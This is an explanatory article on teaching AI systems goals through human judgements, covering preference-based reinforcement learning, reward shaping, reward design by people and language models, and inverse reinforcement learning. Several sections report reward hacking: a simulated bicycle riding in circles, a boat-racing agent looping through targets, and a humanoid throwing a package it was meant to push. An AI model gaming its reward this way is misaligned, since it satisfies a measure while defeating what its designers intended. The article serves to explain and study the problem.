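# Teaching an AI system a goal by judging its behaviour: learning from feedback when the reward cannot be written down or demonstrated

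## What does it mean to set a goal by recognising good behaviour?

Learning from human feedback is a way of training an AI system in which people judge what the system does, and their judgements define its goal. It is meant for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down or demonstrate. The standard example is a backflip, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained the Hopper, a simulated robot consisting of a single jointed leg, to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. Anyone who watches a clip of a second or two can tell whether the robot flipped. Specifying a backflip as a formula over positions and velocities is much harder, though the researchers did produce a flip this way after two hours'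 work.

A person also cannot demonstrate a backflip to the Hopper with their own body, because a gymnast uses two legs, two arms and a spine, while the Hopper has one leg and no other limbs. Somebody might in principle steer its joints with a controller, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that such bodies make demonstration difficult.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning any system that acts, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which may specify one action for each situation or assign a probability to every available action. The sequence of observations and actions in one run is called a trajectory. The reward function gives each step a number, and the return is the sum of these numbers along the trajectory. Training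 adjusts the policy to increase its average return.

Suppose a toy robot hops along a track, and the reward at each step is the distance it moves to the right, in metres. In trajectory A, it hops one metre right twice and then falls back one metre. The rewards are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to a return of 1. In trajectory B, it stands still for one step and then hops one metre right twice. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and the return is 2. By this reward, a policy that tends to produce B is better than one that tends to produce A.

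Researchers usually make later rewards count for a little less. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of a trajectory τ with H steps as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and the action at step h, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, trajectory A earns 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09 and trajectory B earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so B still wins.

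The reward function is the only part of this process that specifies the goal. If it rewards moving left instead of right, the same algorithm will train a robot to hop left. Giving an agent a goal therefore requires a source of reward, or a substitute if nobody can supply one.

The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) replaces only the reward function, using instead a probability, $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, that the judge prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. It uses a probability because judges make mistakes. The agent sees only a finite set of the judge's answers, not ρ itself, and must find the policy that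 complies best with them. Wirth and colleagues concede that this is not yet a single well-defined aim, since answers can contradict one another and satisfying one may make it harder to satisfy another, so someone still has to decide how much each answer counts.

In the toy example, a judge watches both trajectories and says that B is better. The learner gets only that answer, without any numbers. The judge's goal could be "move right as far as possible", but it could also be "never fall back". Comparing A with a robot that does not move at all can distinguish these goals, because A is better under the first and the robot that stays put is better under the second. With enough well-chosen comparisons, a judge can narrow down a goal without stating it.

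### Writing, demonstrating and judging

A person can convey a goal in three main ways. They can write the reward function by hand. They can demonstrate the behaviour, and the learner then either copies it directly (imitation learning) or infers a reward function that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). Or they can let the agent make attempts and judge them. The judgement can be a score, a ranking or a verdict of good or bad, but researchers most often ask the person to compare two clips of the agent's behaviour.

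Demonstrating and judging differ mainly in who performs the behaviour. The expert produces the trajectories in inverse reinforcement learning, whereas the algorithm produces them in preference-based reinforcement learning, which uses comparisons in place of a reward. The two are otherwise closely related. Wirth and colleagues point out that a demonstration can be treated as a large set of comparisons in which the expert's trajectory beats every other trajectory. How well this interpretation holds depends on how well the expert performs.

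Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, rank the options by the expertise they demand of the person, from most to least:

1. assign a reward to any state the agent might be in;
2. demonstrate a solution;
3. correct and improve an attempt by the agent;
4. rank two attempts.

Someone who assigns rewards has to put values on situations in advance, including ones nobody has seen yet. Someone who demonstrates the task doesn't have to assign values, but must be able to perform it well. Correcting an attempt is easier still, because the agent has already produced most of the behaviour and the person only repairs it. Someone who ranks two attempts only has to judge which is better, without producing any of the behaviour.

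The machine has to do more work when the person does less. An agent with a complete reward function only has to compute the best policy for it, but an agent that receives only rankings has to model what the person wants, find behaviour that does well under that model, and choose which attempt to show next so that the person's answer is informative.

This ranking is based on what each task involves rather than on a trial in which people attempted all four. Three of the same researchers had been more guarded two years earlier, when *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) described preference learning as "allegedly less demanding for the expert" than inverse reinforcement learning. The ranking suits tasks like the backflip, which has no rulebook, but it does not hold for every task. In chess, the rules supply the reward (win, draw or loss), while very few people can demonstrate strong play.

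Recognising good behaviour, the least demanding of these options, also requires some competence. Akrour and colleagues note in the 2014 paper that a person may find all of the agent's attempts equally irrelevant at the start of training, and that towards the end the attempts may be so alike that errors become likely. A judge who could only say "backflip" or "not a backflip" would be of little use early in training, when none of the attempts is a backflip. The judge has to be able to say which of two failed attempts is closer to one.

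### Two senses of "unobserved reward"

Researchers describe these methods as learning with an unobserved reward. The phrase covers two different situations. In one, a score exists, but the experimenters withhold it from the agent to test a method. In the other, no score exists.

In most of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. These were eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent could learn about its task only by being told which of two clips was better.

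Even when the score is hidden, an agent may be able to infer the goal from other parts of the environment. In the standard robotics tasks an episode ends when, for example, the robot falls over, which is a strong hint that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced such endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games they blacked out the on-screen score, the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider* and the speedometer in *Enduro*, and they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life. They also removed a penalty for large torques from the robotics rewards because a person watching a video cannot see torque, so a reward that includes it is a poor stand-in for that person's preferences.

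Experimenters who withhold a score from the agent can use it to calculate how well the agent did. Christiano and colleagues call preferences "generated by" a reward function r if the judge always prefers the clip with the higher total reward under r. An agent that learns from such preferences should earn a high return under r. The experimenters know r, so they can compute that return and compare it with the return of an agent trained directly on r. For the toy robot, they would train one copy on distance in metres and another on comparisons, then measure how far each hops.

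When the score is known, a program can also replace the human judge by adding up the true rewards in each clip and picking the clip with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues call this a synthetic oracle. It is fast and free, which is why their robotics results average five runs for the oracle but use a single run per task for human judges.

None of this is available for the backflip, because the simulator has no variable for how good a backflip is. Christiano and colleagues started from a goal in ordinary language, had a person judge attempts against it, and published videos of the outcome. The reward model (the function that the learner fits to the judgements) outputs numbers, but these cannot serve as an independent measure of success. Because the policy was trained to raise those numbers, a high value may mean a good backflip or a flaw in the reward model, and the only remaining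 check is to ask people again.

Counting people's answers gives useful figures, but they record opinions about the behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the MineRL BASALT competition, which sets tasks in *Minecraft* by verbal description because rewards for them are so hard to write by hand. Human judges make the final evaluation by comparing entries in pairs. Researchers have also had people rate the quality of language models' responses to a test set of prompts. If the people who trained the system share a blind spot with those who evaluate it, the figures will not reveal it. A withheld score can, because it does not depend on what anyone thinks of the video.

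Christiano and colleagues say the method is useful in practice where no reward function exists, but the precise measurements all come from tasks that have one. Those tasks are also a favourable sample, since somebody managed to write their rewards down. In the robotics set, every reward is a polynomial of at most second degree in the robot's input features. The problem extends beyond this paper. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which Shin and others judged many standard benchmarks unsuitable for testing these methods because the rewards they required were too simple.

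The instructions to the judges for the ordinary Hopper task were also close to a reward function in words. Contractors read that the robot's centre should move to the right and that height should break ties. This kind of experiment is a useful test of whether a goal can be recovered from hundreds of comparisons, but it does not test whether people can convey a goal they could not have spelled out. The backflip is a better test of that, even though it has no numerical score.

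### Four requirements

Christiano and colleagues list four requirements for a method that handles problems without a well-specified reward. It should solve tasks for which people can only "recognize" the desired behaviour, not necessarily demonstrate it. It should also let non-expert users teach the system, scale to large problems, and need little feedback from the user.

Akrour and colleagues had already given the first requirement as a motivation in 2012. Their example was swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the behaviour but can still rank what the robots do. They attributed this motivation to their own earlier paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). In *APRIL*, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy, but only on small test problems, a standard exercise with a car on a hill and a simulated cancer treatment. In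 2017, Christiano and colleagues presented their contribution as scaling this kind of learning up to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games that the agent sees only as pixels.

A modern reinforcement learning agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than one per cent of the agent's interactions and used a reward model for the rest. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. With the two costs this close, they argue, reducing the number of comparisons further brings diminishing returns.

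The requirement about non-experts is only partly met. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm judged most of the tasks with a withheld score, after reading a one- or two-sentence description. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also includes the backflip among the things that a non-expert's feedback can teach, but according to the research paper, its own authors gave the feedback for the backflip and the other novel behaviours. The behaviours that best fit the first requirement therefore had judges who knew exactly how the learner worked.

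## Why not write the reward function by hand?

Nothing prevents a designer from writing a reward function for a backflip. In 2017, alongside its results on learning from comparisons, OpenAI published one for the Hopper that its researchers had written in two hours. At each step it gives the robot

$$r = \omega \,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v)$$

The code has no comments, but the documentation of Gymnasium and its predecessor Gym, the software libraries that supply the simulated Hopper, identifies the quantities:

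- ω is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, in radians per second.
- h is the height of the torso, in metres.
- p is the torque on each of the three joints (thigh, leg and foot) times the speed at which that joint turns, added up. It is positive when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving and negative when they brake.
- v is the speed at which the torso travels backwards, in metres per second.

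Backward rotation distinguishes a backflip from a hop, so ω multiplies everything else. A robot that stands still gets no reward, whatever its height, and one that turns forwards loses reward. The height term is presumably there to reward leaping, since a robot can also rotate by toppling over. The joint term rewards the hard push needed to jump, and the last term rewards the backward travel of a typical backflip. These three terms have small weights. With the joint and travel terms at zero, raising the torso from 1 metre to 1.5 metres increases the reward by about 12 per cent, while doubling the rotation speed doubles it.

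No term in the formula refers to the foot, the landing or the robot's posture, which make up most of what a viewer would look at. Adding up ω over time gives only how far the torso has turned, so that part of the reward is the same whether the robot lands on its foot or on its head. A good landing increases the reward only indirectly, because a robot lying on its back cannot easily flip again. The robot did learn to flip with this reward, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip it trained from about 900 human comparisons. That is the researchers' own judgement of a pair of animations, and two hours is not long to spend writing a reward.

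A reward for hopping forwards is much easier to write down. The standard reward in Gymnasium consists mainly of the robot's forward speed and a fixed bonus for every step on which it has not fallen. The simulator already computes forward speed, which is very nearly the goal.

### Stating the goal and guiding the learner

A hand-written reward has to specify the goal and also help the agent learn to reach it. A reward of 1 for a completed backflip and 0 for anything else would specify the goal, if somebody could program the test, but it would give the agent very little help. An untrained Hopper twitches and falls over, so it would almost never earn the 1, and a promising failure would get the same 0 as a hopeless one. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. The ω in the backflip formula is an example, because it rewards even the first few degrees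 of rotation.

But the agent maximises its total reward, regardless of whether that reward comes from the hints or the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the target and lost none on the other half.

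Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

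$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. In a long run with γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to nothing. What remains depends only on the starting state, which the policy cannot influence. Shaping of this kind therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

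For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the target. Ignoring the discount, riding from 100 metres away to 60 metres away would earn 40, riding back out would lose 40, and a full circle would earn nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that any additive hint that doesn't meet the condition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extended this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves.

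The backflip formula does not have this form, and it has a small loophole like the bicycle's. Suppose the Hopper rocks backwards by one radian with its torso at 1.2 metres, then forwards by one radian with its torso at 0.8 metres. If the joint and travel terms are zero, it gains 1.36 in reward and loses 1.24, a net gain of 0.12 per cycle. One full backward turn at 1.2 metres gains about 8.5, as much as about seventy cycles of rocking, which may be why the robot flipped instead.

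Potential-based shaping protects a goal only if somebody has already stated it correctly. In 2016 researchers trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The game gave points for hitting targets, and the agent learned to loop through three of them repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Adding safe hints would not have helped, because the base reward itself was wrong. The bicycle and the boat are both cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its training reward without doing what the designer intended. (Reward models learned from judgements have errors of their own.) For the backflip, the difficulty comes even earlier, because the designer has no correct base reward to add hints to.

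### How practitioners arrive at their rewards

In practice, people write a reward, train an agent, look at the outcome and edit the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also cite a review by Knox and others of reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, in which every publication surveyed reported the same practice.

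To see how well this works, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each with a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose a reward for each of four conditions (hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither). One correct answer was 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every learning algorithm on offer could learn from it.

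Even so, 97 per cent of the participants shaped their rewards, and 53 per cent submitted a reward that made an unintended policy optimal in at least some layouts. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they judged best, and −1 to being both, which they judged worst. They gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. Each value is reasonable for a single moment, but when the rewards are added up over time, the optimal behaviour is to stand beside the water and drink indefinitely. The agent can collect 0.3 a step there, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step once it gets thirsty.

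Booth and colleagues report that 83 per cent of the participants set their numbers by ranking how good each condition was, and only 30 per cent remarked on how reward accumulates. People seem able to say which situation is better but poor at choosing numbers whose sum an optimiser will maximise. This supports using comparisons, but only to the extent that the learner converts them into numbers properly.

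Reward functions tuned by trial and error also tend to fit one training set-up. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the same grid world at different discount factors and found that the rankings hardly agreed. The rank correlation between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A reward function that worked in trials may therefore suit only the algorithm it was tested with.

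The participants were mostly students, and anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert. An hour is also less than most designers would spend on a reward. But the task was far easier than writing a reward for a backflip, because it had four numbers to set and a known right answer.

### Letting a language model write the code

If people are bad at writing rewards, perhaps a language model can do it for them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the best-known system of this kind, using GPT-4. It works as follows:

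1. The language model receives the source code of the simulated environment and a description of the task in words, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A fitness function, F, scores the policies, and the best candidate survives.
4. The language model receives that candidate with a summary of how each component of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

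The cycle runs five times, and the researchers repeated the whole search five times per task, training up to 400 policies for each. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. However, the 83 per cent (24 tasks) includes tasks where Eureka only matched the human reward. The result is still impressive, especially as the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. Some of the winning rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones.

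However, Eureka needs F, the definition of success, as an input. For the tasks with two robot hands, the benchmark supplies F as a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The language model therefore takes over guiding the learner after a person has stated the goal. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want and that many open-ended tasks have no F. For such cases, they had a person watch the robot and describe in words what to correct. A simulated humanoid taught to run this way was somewhat slower than one trained with the best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 users preferred its gait.

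Later systems have mostly improved the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises candidate rewards into a tree and explores its promising branches. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the model that writes the rewards, using the resulting policies' performance on a validation set as the training signal. *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward code. Stronger language models have not removed the need for an outside measure either. When *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reran a small version of Eureka's procedure with GPT-6 Astra, the model still received feedback from a task evaluation after each round. Each revision also requires full training runs before anyone knows whether it helped, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out.

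A better search makes a poor F more of a problem. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026) describes a task in which a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. The success test checks whether the package arrives. Eureka, here running on GPT-5, found rewards that made the humanoid throw the package. Eureka's feedback consisted of numbers, which can look the same whether the package is thrown or pushed.

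Lee and colleagues' own system has GPT-5 watch videos of each trained policy, score every part of the instruction, describe what went wrong and revise the code. In one round the humanoid was shoving the box with its torso, so the model rewrote the reward to pay for forward movement only while both hands touched the box. The researchers measured how well the behaviour followed the instruction by having another model, GPT-4.1, rate videos on a scale that they normalised to run from 0 to 1. These are the averages over four whole-body tasks for a humanoid and twelve tabletop tasks for a robot arm:

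| Source of the reward | Humanoid: follows instruction | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (shaped reward) | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Eureka | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Lee and colleagues' system | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often than the new system, whose success rate was 0.42. The new system's gain was in how the robot did the task, which the success test ignores. Since one OpenAI model judged during training and another judged the result, some of the gain may reflect preferences or blind spots they share. Somebody or something still has to look at what the robot does. CARD, a system described in *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), asks a language model whether the resulting behaviour matches the objective, even though the paper's title implies that language models have made reward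 engineering obsolete.

### People choosing among videos

In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave that role back to people. ICPL stands for in-context preference learning, because the preferences go into the language model's prompt instead of being used to fit a separate reward model. The language model writes six reward functions, a policy is trained on each, and a person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the code for those two reward functions, along with records of how training went, and writes six more. Choosing the best of six takes five pairwise comparisons, and choosing the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and picking an overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

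Yu and colleagues first tested the method with a program standing in for the person, which picked the best and worst using a score that the language model never saw. On the Ant task, a standard test with a four-legged robot, they obtained these scores, each the best of five runs:

| Method | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, which learns a reward model from scratch | 15,000 comparisons | 8.5 |
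| Language model alone | none | 9.4 |
| Eureka | the score itself | 10.9 |
| ICPL | 49 comparisons | 12.0 |

The saving over PEBBLE looks enormous partly because the language model was given a description of the task and PEBBLE was not. Even without feedback, the language model scored higher than PEBBLE. The comparisons raised its score from 9.4 to 12.0, but repeated runs varied by about two points. When five volunteers made the comparisons instead of the program, the method still beat the language model alone on three of five tasks, by the researchers' count.

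In a more telling test, Yu and colleagues chose a task that had no score, making a humanoid jump "like a real human". The most common result was what they call a leg-lift jump, in which the humanoid raises one leg and pushes off with the other. This counts as a jump if the measure is height off the ground, but the researchers found that candidates of this kind hardly improved in later rounds. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. A program measuring height would have ranked that video near the bottom. After a few more rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off. When 20 new volunteers compared this jump with the best one produced without feedback, 17 preferred it.

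That experiment is small, with two volunteers assigned to the new task and a vote on one pair of videos. It is also slow, because people wait several hours between rounds while new policies train. But it bears on the claim that language models make human judging unnecessary, because the model wrote all the code and the goal still came from a person who could recognise a better jump. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes another reward-writing system, Text2Reward, that also refines its code using human feedback.

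### Goals that a program can check

Writing the reward by hand is the better choice when a program can test for what the designer wants. Such a test takes almost no computing power and, unlike people, who get tired, can score every step in thousands of simulations at once. People can also read the code and correct it. In most of Lee and colleagues' tabletop tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere, the main goal is to get an object into the right place. On those tasks, Eureka did nearly as well without videos as the system that used them. In Hungry Thirsty, Booth and colleagues compared 107 of the rewards their participants had tried, keeping only those that encoded the intended behaviour in easy layouts. For two of the four learning algorithms, the best of the 107 simply tested whether the agent was hungry.

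For some goals, a program is also a more reliable judge than a person. In one task that Yu and colleagues left out of their human trials, a robotic dog has to follow randomly chosen movement commands. A person can't easily tell from the video alone whether the dog is obeying, but a program that has the command and the dog's velocity can check by subtracting one from the other.

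## Why not demonstrate the behaviour and infer the reward from that?

People can often perform a task without being able to write down its reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A driver trades off speed, the distance to the car in front, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify those weights. People teaching a teenager to drive demonstrate how to do it instead of specifying the weights.

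Copying an expert directly means training a policy to predict which action the expert took in each situation. This works poorly on a motorway, where the traffic is different every time. Small mistakes also take the policy into situations the expert never met, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger mistakes. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes this compounding of errors as one of the main drawbacks of direct copying.

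Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward behind a demonstration. For example, if the learner works out that a driver was avoiding collisions, it can avoid them in traffic the driver never encountered.

### Finding a reward that explains a demonstration

Let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. IRL looks for a reward function R such that, for every other policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi_E\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

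In words, the expert's average return must be at least as high as anyone else's. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition. Both sides are then 0, so a driver who heads straight for the ditch is as optimal as the careful driver. Many other rewards also make the observed policy optimal, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treats this as the central difficulty. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out that even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour does not determine the true reward. Every IRL method therefore needs an additional rule for choosing among the possible rewards. Ng and Russell suggested choosing one under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

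Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into a practical algorithm. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \varphi(s)$. In driving, one feature might be whether the car has just hit something and another whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's average return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where μ(π) lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. The algorithm works as follows:

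1. Take any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, in a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Train a new policy on those weights and compute its feature totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.

Suppose a person steers the toy robot from earlier three steps to the right, and it stays upright throughout. One feature counts steps to the right and the other counts steps spent upright, so without discounting the expert's totals are (3, 3). The learner's first policy stands still, so its totals are (0, 3). The weights that best separate the two are (1, 0), with a margin of 3. Weights of zero would give a margin of 0, so this rule excludes them.

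A robot trained on the weights (1, 0) gets no reward for staying on its foot, so it might tumble to the right, with totals of (3, 0). The best weights are now about (0.71, 0.71), under which the expert beats both earlier policies by a margin of 2.12. A policy trained on these weights moves right and stays upright. Its totals match the expert's, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

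The person may not have cared about staying upright, in which case the second weight is wrong. Abbeel and Ng accept this possibility. They prove only that, if the features can express the expert's unknown reward, the algorithm finds a policy whose return under that reward is within ε of the expert's. This is because a policy that collects as much of every feature as the expert does will do about as well, however the expert weighs the features.

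Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) also used a margin in *Maximum Margin Planning*, but theirs varies with the policy being compared. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) explain in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* that the teacher's example must score better than any other policy by an amount scaled to a loss, which measures how far that policy departs from the example. A route that differs from the driver's by one street need only score slightly worse, while a route through the wrong part of town must score much worse.

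### Allowing for mistakes

A margin is hard to achieve when the demonstrator is inconsistent. If a driver takes the bridge on Monday and the tunnel on Tuesday under identical conditions, no reward makes each choice clearly better than the other. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note that this problem arises often, because people's behaviour is imperfect and the features never capture everything that influenced it.

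Their alternative treats the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, picks good trajectories. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ lists the feature totals along ζ, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The learner chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Zero weights would make every route across the city equally likely, however absurd, so weights that favour the routes people actually drive explain the data better.

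The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average feature totals, but only the exponential one adds no preference beyond what those totals require.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on position data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips kept out of training. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for choosing the fastest route. This is a useful gain, but a reward can predict routes well without being the one the drivers had in mind. The task also suits IRL unusually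 well, because taxi drivers demonstrate good routes as part of their job.

### What the demonstrator has to provide

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs someone who can demonstrate the behaviour in a form the learner can use. Zhang and colleagues note that most IRL methods assume that demonstrations record both states and actions. A video of a gymnast is not enough for these methods because it shows where the limbs are but not what the muscles are doing.

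The demonstrator also has to be good. Abbeel and Ng allow an expert who tries to maximise the reward without fully succeeding, but they guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the expert. Training in Ziebart and colleagues' method finishes when the learner's average feature totals equal the demonstrator's, so the two perform equally well whatever the true weights are.

Finally, the learner needs a model of how the demonstrator errs, and its conclusions depend on which model it uses. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each road a probability of one third. An older kind of model, which assigns probabilities to the choice at each junction, gives the separate road one half and the other two a quarter each. If drivers split evenly among the three roads, a learner using Ziebart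 and colleagues' model would correctly conclude that the roads are equally good. With the older model, the learner would expect half the drivers on the separate road, find only a third there, and conclude that drivers dislike it.

### When nobody can perform the task

There may be no one who can demonstrate the behaviour because the robot's body is unlike a human one. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag point out that the teacher and the robot usually have different degrees of freedom, meaning different numbers and kinds of independently moving joints. A person may therefore show the robot a movement that it cannot make. If the robot produces the attempts itself, the teacher only judges movements it can make. The teacher and the robot may also have different senses. In one of their experiments, a robot had to find its way through a maze using infrared sensors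 so limited that they gave the same readings in different places. A person looking down on the maze could steer the robot to the target, but would be using information the robot does not have.

Swarm robotics, the same researchers' motivating case, raises a different problem. The designer has a goal for a whole group of small robots, but the program runs in each robot, which senses only its immediate surroundings. They compare this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony completes a given task. To demonstrate that behaviour, a person would have to act as one ant, and nobody knows what that ant should do. But the same person may well be able to watch the colony and tell that it did better today than yesterday.

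This is a good argument for learning from judgements, but the early experiments hardly tested it. The largest group in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* was two robots, which had to synchronise their movements while running the same policy. Akrour and colleagues did not test *APRIL* on a swarm.

Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023), in *Show me what you want*, have since found a way around part of the problem. They agree that earlier methods could learn a swarm's behaviour from demonstrations only if somebody had already programmed robots to perform it. In their method, the user demonstrates the result instead, marking where the robots should end up without saying how they should get there. The features measure how close each robot is to landmarks, such as a black patch on the floor, and to its nearest neighbour. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm then infers a reward from these final positions,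 and an existing design program builds a controller to maximise it.

From five marked arrangements per mission, the method produced controllers for swarms of 20 robots on four missions, including gathering on a black disc and spreading out while avoiding three forbidden areas. In simulation, the swarms performed about as well as those designed by two methods given the true objective. All three methods did worse on physical robots, but the new one still performed about as well as the better of the other two. It used fifty times as many simulation runs, which Gharbi and colleagues regard as compensation for having to infer the objective.

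The result weakens the claim that swarm behaviour cannot be demonstrated, at least for missions in which only the final arrangement matters. Gharbi and colleagues limit their claim to those missions, which they say make up a large share of those studied. Their method would not help with the two synchronised robots, because moving in step has no final arrangement to mark.

In a third kind of case, the task requires more skill than the demonstrator has. Zhang and colleagues compare the human teacher to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still improve the athlete. The coach could demonstrate the task only at their own level. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself and could beat an earlier program that had started by imitating human experts. This is some evidence that expert demonstrations can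 hold a learner back, but the rules of Go supply the reward, so the self-taught program didn't need a human judge either.

An IRL learner can try to outdo its teacher by maximising the inferred reward. That should help if the teacher made random mistakes, since the reward describes what the teacher was trying to do. It helps much less if the teacher has reached the limit of their ability. If the teacher can make the toy robot hop only one metre at a time, the demonstrations fit a preference for one-metre hops just as well as a preference for long ones.

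### Demonstrations and rankings compared

In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues list three differences between IRL and their own method of learning from rankings:

- **What the expert provides.** IRL starts with an optimal trajectory, which by assumption beats everything the agent will produce. The ranking method receives one bit of information at a time, namely whether the latest attempt is better than the best so far.
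- **How the agent improves.** In each round, IRL solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, using a model that can generate experience. The ranking method searches directly among policies.
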